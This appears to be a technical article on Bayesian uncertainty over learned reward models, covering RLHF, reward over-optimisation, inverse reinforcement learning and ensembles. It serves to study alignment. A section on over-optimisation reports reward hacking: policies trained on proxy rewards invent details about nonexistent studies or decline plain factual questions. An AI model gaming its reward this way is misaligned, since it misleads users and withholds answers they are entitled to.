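# Bayesian Uncertainty over Reward Models: Averaging, Thompson Sampling and Worst-Case Optimisation

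## Learned reward functions and how optimising them goes wrong

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for some person. Designers use reward functions to train AI systems. The function scores the results of a system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A designer can write down the reward function for chess, but nobody can do that for "a helpful answer", so developers estimate it from human feedback, such as choices between options, ratings or demonstrations. This feedback always fits more than one function. In a Bayesian approach, the system assigns a probability to each of many candidate functions based on the feedback, and takes all of them into account when choosing actions.

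Developers usually take the simpler approach of fitting one reward function and optimising it as if it were the truth. This works up to a point, but further optimisation goes wrong in a way that researchers have measured fairly precisely.

### Learning a reward from choices

The rule by which a system chooses what to do is its policy. For a language model, the policy is the probability π(y) with which the model produces each response y to a prompt. (Rewards and policies both depend on the prompt, which the formulas below leave out for readability.)

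People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. This network, which estimates the reward, is called the reward model. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. Developers later applied the method to language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

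To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins. Training searches for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

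The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so pairwise data can identify relative rewards but no absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model also predicts that people will sometimes pick the worse response, but it underestimates how often this happens on easy pairs, where the predicted error rate falls towards zero while people still make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

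### Two ways to optimise a learned reward

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as high as possible on it. Developers rarely do this without a brake, because the policy can drift into responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual brake is a KL penalty. Write π₀ for the reference policy, which is the model before optimisation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and its unit is the nat. Reinforcement learning then aims to maximise

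E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the policy's own responses and β sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β · KL(π‖q), where q is the right-hand side. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q.

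So the optimal policy multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential in the reward. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A one-point overestimate by the reward model raises a response's relative probability as much as a real advantage of one point, and this causes most of the trouble with learned rewards.

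Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all with the reward model, and returns the winner. Its distance from the reference policy is at most

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression follows from ranking all possible responses from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1, assuming each is so rare that draws almost never repeat. A single draw is then uniform on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that density, averaged over best-of-n draws, is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even heavy sampling stays fairly close to the reference policy.

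Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had long quoted it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true divergence for long free-form responses, where repeats are rare, as long as n is not too large.

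### The rise and fall of the true reward

Reward over-optimisation means pushing a learned reward so far that its score keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exactly computable example with five possible outputs, where the learned reward overrates two rare, poor ones. The reference policy earns a true reward of 0.31. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient β first raises this to about 0.67, but by β = 0.05 it has fallen to 0.40. The true reward rises at first because the overrated outputs are so rare under the reference policy that the exponential weighting of the learned reward has to grow large before they dominate.

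Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart this curve systematically for language models. Measuring the true reward with human judges at every step would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

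The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a is roughly the initial rate of gain, and b measures how quickly errors in the proxy reduce the gain. The second formula breaks down very near zero, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the maximum gain and allows four times the KL before the gain starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the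 reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially. Making the policy larger changed surprisingly little, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty ended the policy's drift sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the reference policy, so it was about as useful as stopping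 early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

The gold reward can fall, rather than just level off, only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, and the reward model may then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to errors of this sort. Random noise alone would not cause a decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score increases both the gold reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. When the two variances are equal, half of each gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward, and the gold reward never falls.

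The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what people choose and what they want.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that any amount of optimisation could reach grew like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The paper's theoretical explanation is that comparisons give no information about the quality of responses they don't include. In its simplified model, optimisation can therefore do no better than pick the best response covered by the comparisons, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only like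 the square root of log N.

The law implies that the useful KL budget also grows with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak gain by roughly 40%. The exact form of this growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as its square root, and slightly better when the labels are noisy.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how much of a reward gain is real. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, with a standard KL penalty, and scored the results with two 8-billion-parameter gold models. They put all the rewards on a common scale and computed the share of the proxy's gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores. At the end of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on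 the pairing of policy and proxy. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. The gold reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

The unbacked gains came from identifiable habits. Neither proxy could check facts, but one gave high scores to confident detail and the other to displays of diligence. Policies trained against the first invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The same models had done so in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, so the proxy strengthened an existing fault. The second proxy had a larger effect. Policies trained against it failed to answer 67% and 98% of plain factual questions, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

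With best-of-64 sampling, the unbacked share also fell with more training data, from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. These are small models, and the shares may well differ for the largest commercial systems.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, so an error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate is a sign of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in human answers that remains however much data one collects. Suppose a thousand people compare a short answer with a long one and 600 prefer the short one. The difference in reward is then known quite well, at about 0.4 under Bradley–Terry, but there is still aleatoric uncertainty about the next person's choice, since they have only about a 60% chance of preferring the short answer. If the question is instead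 on a subject that no annotator has ever seen, the difference in reward could be almost anything. That uncertainty is epistemic, because a few hundred comparisons would settle much of it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes measuring epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and recording how far their estimates disagree. It proposes measuring aleatoric uncertainty by collecting several human ratings of the same action and recording their spread. In practice, people's ratings differ widely. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 60% to 75%, and they flipped a quarter of the labels in their version of the gold-model experiment to imitate this disagreement.

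An ordinary reward model returns a single score for each response, which, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, neglects epistemic uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry probability does not capture it either. A predicted 50% may mean that people split evenly on the pair, or that the model was trained on nothing like it and its two scores happen to coincide. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) concludes that one needs a distribution over rewards instead of a single score.

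Over-optimisation is mainly an epistemic problem. The gold model of Gao and colleagues labelled its pairs without noise, so disagreement among annotators cannot explain the decline they saw. The decline came from what the proxies had failed to learn, for lack of data or capacity. Optimisation favours high scores even in regions where no comparison has tested them. A system that estimated how well its data supported each score could give less weight to the poorly supported ones. This helps only if the uncertainty is large where the errors are large, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* simply assumes.

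### Four responses and three candidate reward functions

Suppose that, after receiving some feedback, a system assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three remaining candidate reward functions, R1, R2 and R3. The system can give one of four responses, A to D. All three reward functions use the same unit and zero point, so their values are comparable across columns.

| Response | R1 (probability 0.5) | R2 (probability 0.3) | R3 (probability 0.2) |
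|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 8 | −8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Which response should the system give?

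## From human choices to a belief over reward functions

The answer depends on the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which change whenever the person gives more feedback. Bayes' rule determines by how much. For a candidate reward function R and new data D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D).

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the new data. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that the person would have behaved as they did if R described what they want. P(R | D) is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next piece of feedback. P(D) is the same for every candidate R and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

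The likelihood is the hard part. It needs a model of how people choose, including how often and in what way they choose badly.

### One comparison, two noise levels

Suppose the person compares B with C and prefers C. The Bradley–Terry model gives the likelihood of this choice once it includes a number α for how reliably the person picks the better option:

P(C preferred to B | R) = σ(α · (R(C) − R(B))).

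Researchers call α the rationality coefficient. When α = 0, the person chooses at random, and when α is large, they almost never pick the worse option. The formula in the previous section had α = 1.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R(C) − R(B) | −4 | −3 | 10 |
| Likelihood with α = 1 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| Posterior with α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood with α = 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
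| Posterior with α = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

R1 and R2 both rate B above C, so if either is true, the person made a mistake. With α = 1, mistakes of that size are so rare that the probability of R3 rises to 90%. With α = 0.2, the person makes them about a third of the time, and the probability of R3 rises only to 40%.

Before the comparison, B had the highest average reward, at 5.8. With α = 1, the averages for A, B, C and D become 4.0, −6.3, 2.4 and 3.3, so A is best. With α = 0.2, they become 4.0, 2.3, 4.1 and 3.4, so C is narrowly best. More generally, B has the highest average when α is below about 0.06, C when α is between about 0.06 and 0.25, and A when α is higher. The best action therefore depends on the assumed noise level, even though the person made the same choice in every case.

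### Learning from behaviour over time

A system can also infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave this task a Bayesian form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

They describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action then includes whatever it leads to. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a; R), is the total discounted reward that the person can expect under R if they take action a in state s and act optimally from then on. The likelihood of an observed action is

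P(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(α · Q*(s, a′; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. This is the softmax likelihood. For a single choice between two responses it reduces to the formula used for B and C. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is pursuing reward, not exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. The likelihoods of the separate actions then multiply.

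Even a complete record of someone's behaviour can fit several explanations. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, a person keeps returning to a state s1, where their usual action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. They may value s1 itself, or go there for the chance of reaching s2 or s3.

The prior can help separate such explanations. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely, while a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks where most states hardly matter. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. Once the player has the treasure, for example, it makes no difference whether a door is locked.

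The posterior rarely has a usable formula, so they drew samples from it with a random walk called PolicyWalk:

1. Start at a random reward function on a fine grid, and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Divide the neighbour's posterior density by the current one. Move to the neighbour with that probability, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one. Otherwise stay.
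4. Repeat many times, recording each position.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk depends only on the ratio of two posterior densities, so P(D) cancels and does not need to be computed.

Computing the density takes the most computation because it depends on Q*, and finding Q* for a new reward function means solving a planning problem. The value of an action depends on the best action in the next state, the best one after that, and so on. A walk of many thousands of steps can require solving many thousands of these problems. PolicyWalk avoids some of this work by checking whether the old policy is still optimal for the neighbouring reward function. If it is not, the algorithm replans starting from the old policy, which usually needs only small changes.

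Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which returns a single reward function.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes one line:

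R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over actions a′ in the next state s′ and E averages over the states that might come next. The future is already contained in the Q-values, so one only has to subtract it. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a sampler called ValueWalk on this identity. It proposes Q-values instead of rewards, uses them directly in the likelihood, and subtracts to get the rewards that the prior needs. The calculation also has a gradient, which lets the sampler make long moves towards probable regions instead of small random steps.

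The comparison used square grids where an agent walks to a goal. The table gives the computing time in seconds per effective sample. The number of effective samples is adjusted for similarity between successive samples.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246.4 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

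The posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk agreed on the smallest grid, where they were compared. ValueWalk also works on tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, but it needed 2 to 19 hours of training on those tasks, while AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) took 1 to 5 minutes.

AVRIL is faster because it uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with curve fitting. One chooses a convenient family of distributions q, often bell curves, and looks for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Substituting Bayes' rule into that divergence gives

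KL(q ‖ posterior) = log P(D) − E[log P(D | R)] + KL(q ‖ prior),

where E averages over reward functions drawn from q. The first term does not depend on q. Fitting therefore means explaining the data well while staying close to the prior, and ordinary neural-network training can do this. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its reward distribution on a similar balance, with a different measure of how badly a reward function fits the demonstrations.

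AVRIL is fast, but it learns a distribution over rewards and only a single estimate of the Q-values, and tying the two together makes the reward distribution much too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with QVIRL, which fits a joint bell-curve distribution to the Q-values and derives the rewards by subtraction. The subtraction involves the maximum of several Q-values, which does not follow a bell curve, so QVIRL has to approximate it.

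On 100 random grids of 64 states, with five short demonstrations each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL and 89% for ValueWalk. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, policies based on the average reward scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. These scores are close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that gives no posterior.

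These are good results for a problem that had been limited to toy examples, though reward models with billions of parameters need cruder approximations. The demonstrators in the grid tests were also simulated agents that followed the softmax rule exactly, so the intervals may be much less accurate for real people.

### A written reward function as evidence

Designers who write a reward function by hand usually have particular situations in mind, and the function may give bad results in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a definition of it. The paper assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for.

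In their model, the reward of a path is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ records features of the path, such as the number of steps on grass, and w holds the weight of each feature. Suppose the designer writes weights w̃, and an agent following them in the design environment produces average features φ̃. If the true weights are w, the probability of the designer writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(α · w·φ̃) / Z(w),

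where α now measures how good the designer is at this job. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function the designer could have written, and each of those requires its own plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. One was to use a random sample of alternatives. The other was to pretend that the designer had supplied α demonstrations with features φ̃, and then to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

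The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The designer considers dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps also contain 5% lava. No path in the design environment touches lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every function the designer could have written. The designer's choice gives the robot information about the grass weight, but its likelihood is the same for every lava weight, so the posterior for the lava weight equals the prior.

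A robot that takes the written reward function literally may walk straight across lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample reward weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, and it ended up on lava much less often. The worst-case planning was essential, because a robot that maximised average reward would have acted on the average lava weight as if that weight were known.

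The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each terrain, provided the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier's labels of dirt, grass and target. Those labels are not a linear function of the numbers, so the robot had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour the labels produced and estimate how uncertain that reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected that it would be better to use the posterior to query the designer.

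Two follow-up papers extended the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment and combines these functions as joint evidence. It found that this was easier for designers and improved performance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward function need not belong to the set the designer chooses from, since a designer who can only write simple functions may still want something more complicated.

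### What behaviour cannot determine

More data from the design environment would never determine the reward weight of lava. Some other features of a reward function remain undetermined however much behaviour one observes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which ones for the common kinds of data.

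Additive constants are the simplest case. In a task that never ends, adding c to the reward of every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so behaviour stays the same. In a task that can end, a constant may change behaviour, since a positive one rewards longer episodes. Constants also affect worst-case optimisation, because they can change which candidate reward function gives a policy its lowest value.

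Reward shaping is more general. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward of moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the discounted rewards along a path are added up, each Φ(s′) term cancels the −Φ(s) term of the next step. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every path from that state. For example, a reward function that gives positive reward for each step towards a goal and negative reward for each step back can produce the same behaviour as one that gives reward only on arrival. Skalse and colleagues proved that the choices of a softmax demonstrator with known α determine the reward function only up to shaping of this kind and changes that leave each action's average reward the same.

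Whether choices determine the scale of the reward function depends on what is known about the noise in them. If people never made mistakes, a comparison would show which option is better but not by how much, so R and 10·R would fit equally well. Under the softmax model, people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, so the error rate carries information about the size of the difference. A 73% preference means a difference of 1 if α = 1 and a difference of 5 if α = 0.2, so the data determine only the product α·R when α is unknown. Noisy choices can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, though Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

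This does no harm while the system acts in the environment where it learned, because reward functions that differ only by constants, shaping or scale rank all policies alike there. Problems begin when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 100 for X and −100 for Y is then indistinguishable from zero for both. If the probabilities shift to 60% and 40%, the action is worth 20 under the first function and still 0 under the second. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in how actions lead to outcomes, or in the discount factor, can make two functions that fit the same behaviour disagree as much as any two functions can.

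When several reward functions predict the same behaviour, a Bayesian system's relative confidence in them depends only on its prior. More data of the same kind won't change this, but a different kind of data can. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining data sources reduces the ambiguity when each source leaves different questions open, and suggested observing people in several environments.

### When the model of human error is wrong

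So far we have assumed that people choose as the likelihood describes. Real people do not, and the objection to reward inference is that this mismatch can make a system confident in the wrong reward function. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate best predicts the recorded behaviour. If the model of human error is wrong, that candidate may not be the true reward function.

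This can happen in the running example. Suppose R1 is true and the person's α is 0.2, but the system assumes α = 1. The person compares B and C 20 times and picks C 6 times, which is typical at that noise level. With α = 1, C should win 1.8% of the time under R1 and 4.7% under R2. Both figures are far below the observed 30%, but R2's is closer, so its probability rises to about 99%. The system then gives response D, which is best under R2 but worth nothing under R1. With the correct α, it would have assigned about 65% to R1 and 35% to R2, and given B, which is worth 10 to this person.

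The system can also be wrong about the kind of mistake people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared correct models of various biases with a default softmax model, and found that using the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see the one further away. A system using the softmax model would treat this as evidence that the distant reward is not much better. When the system had the correct model of the bias, irrational behaviour was sometimes more informative than rational behaviour.

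A system may also misjudge which options the person had. Someone who buys peanuts may have wanted something the shop did not stock. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the worst of these errors can push the system strongly towards the opposite of the true reward, while others do much less harm.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, so Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

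Their reply to it is a second theorem. If the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a constant c measuring how strongly it curves, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · expected KL(person ‖ model).

Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in the inferred reward. In simulations with several biases and in a lunar-landing game played by real people, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. These results apply to single best estimates of the reward, not to posteriors over it.

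Skalse and Abate find this reassurance too weak. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, though data rarely determine one, and do not establish when the concavity condition holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error, because the functions 0.001·R and −0.001·R are very close but rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

Their own theorems show which errors are harmless even with unlimited data. If the system must rank all policies correctly, the softmax model tolerates a wrong α and no other error, because a wrong α only rescales the learned reward. A system that assumes α = 1 for a person with α = 0.2 would learn 0.2·R1, which ranks all policies as R1 does. This was impossible in the running example because 0.2·R1 was not among the three candidates. If the system only has to find the best policy, the softmax model tolerates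 many more errors, since it is enough that the person's most frequent action in each state is always the best one.

Short-sighted people fail even that test, and Skalse and Abate found that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues had derived a reassuring bound for the same bias, but they assume away the ambiguity and irregular behaviour that Skalse and Abate allow, so the results are compatible. However, Skalse and Abate's measure of error is more relevant to a system that will act on what it learns, and the softmax model is fragile by that measure.

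Behaviour is far more plentiful than deliberate feedback, so a lot depends on whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can learn values from it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that "we should probably give up on IRL" if errors in the reward are not roughly proportional to errors in the human model.

One response is to be uncertain about the human model as well. If the system in the running example gives α = 1 and α = 0.2 equal probability before the single choice of C over B, its posterior over the reward functions becomes about 0.25, 0.18 and 0.57. A is then the best response on average. The probability of α = 0.2 rises from 50% to 66%, because a noisier person is more likely to make a choice that was unlikely under the prior.

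This works when the possible kinds of error are few and known. Learning the whole human model from the same behaviour is much harder. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system that attempts this and prefers simple explanations will always find degenerate explanations that fit the behaviour. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

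## Estimating the uncertainty of a large reward model

With three candidate reward functions, the posterior takes a few lines of arithmetic. But in a neural reward model, every possible setting of the weights is a candidate, and a large language model has billions of weights. Bayes' rule still applies, but its denominator P(D) is now an integral over billions of dimensions, which nobody can compute. A random walk such as PolicyWalk doesn't need P(D), but it would have to rescore the training comparisons at every step, and it would need far too many steps in a space this large. Even a bell curve over the weights is too big to store, because it needs a number for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 billion billion numbers, or about 100 million terabytes at two bytes each.

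Practical methods approximate the posterior in one of two ways. Some train several networks, or several small parts of one network, and treat them as samples from the posterior. Others train a single network and fit a Gaussian around some of its weights. Both give each response y an average reward r(y) and an uncertainty u(y), usually a standard deviation.

### Ensembles

The simplest method is to train K reward models on the same task and compare their scores. If r_k(y) is the score from model k, then

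r(y) = (1/K) · Σ r_k(y) and u(y) = √( Σ (r_k(y) − r(y))² / (K − 1) ).

All K models fit the training comparisons about equally well, so they should agree on responses like those in the data. On other responses, their scores depend on random details of training that differ between models.

An ensemble can also separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty about a person's next choice. Let p_k be the probability, according to model k, that the person prefers y to y′, and let p be the average of these probabilities. Counting the person's answer as 1 or 0, its variance is

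p(1 − p) = variance of the p_k + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If two models both predict 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are 0.16 and 0.09.

The models need some source of variety. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained all of that copy's weights on human comparisons. They also bootstrapped the data, giving every comparison an equal chance of counting twice or not at all for each model.

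Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points on held-out data from the training distribution. But when two models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

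A full ensemble of K reward models needs K times the compute for training and scoring, and K times the storage. Giving each model its own pretraining run also multiplies the pretraining compute by K, which is infeasible for the largest models.

### Centring the rewards

The spread of an ensemble's scores measures uncertainty about preferences only if its members share a zero point. Pairwise comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so each model can learn a different level for each prompt. Suppose one model scores two responses at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 13 and 11. Both predict an 88% preference for the first response, so they agree completely about the person's preferences, yet the standard deviation of each response's score is 7.1. A cautious system that took the lowest score for each response would use the first model every time.

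Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each pair, proportional to

(r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, so both models in the example would move towards 1 and −1. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not need the penalty because the labels fix the level. *RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

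The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the models' levels may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. Where the application allows it, it is safer to measure the spread of the difference r_k(y) − r_k(y′) between two responses to the same prompt, because each model's level cancels in the subtraction.

### Sharing most of the network

Most of a reward model's weights come from a pretrained language model, and an ensemble needs much less compute and memory if its members share them. The version that needs the least freezes the language model and trains only small networks, called heads, on top of it. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each head turns the embedding into a reward. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a head with two hidden layers of 128 units has about 540,000 weights. Twenty such heads add roughly 0.15% to a model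 of 7 billion parameters, and the large network needs to run only once per response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses heads of this kind, and combines their mean r(y) and standard deviation u(y) into a lower bound, r(y) − β·u(y), and an upper bound, r(y) + β·u(y), with β chosen by hand.

Small heads trained on the same embeddings tend to converge on similar functions. To keep them apart, *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. This penalty also has a Bayesian justification. In linear regression with normally distributed noise, the trained members are exact samples from the posterior if each one starts from a random draw from the prior, is suitably penalised for moving away from it, and trains on data with matching random noise added. Neural heads trained on comparisons only approximate such samples.

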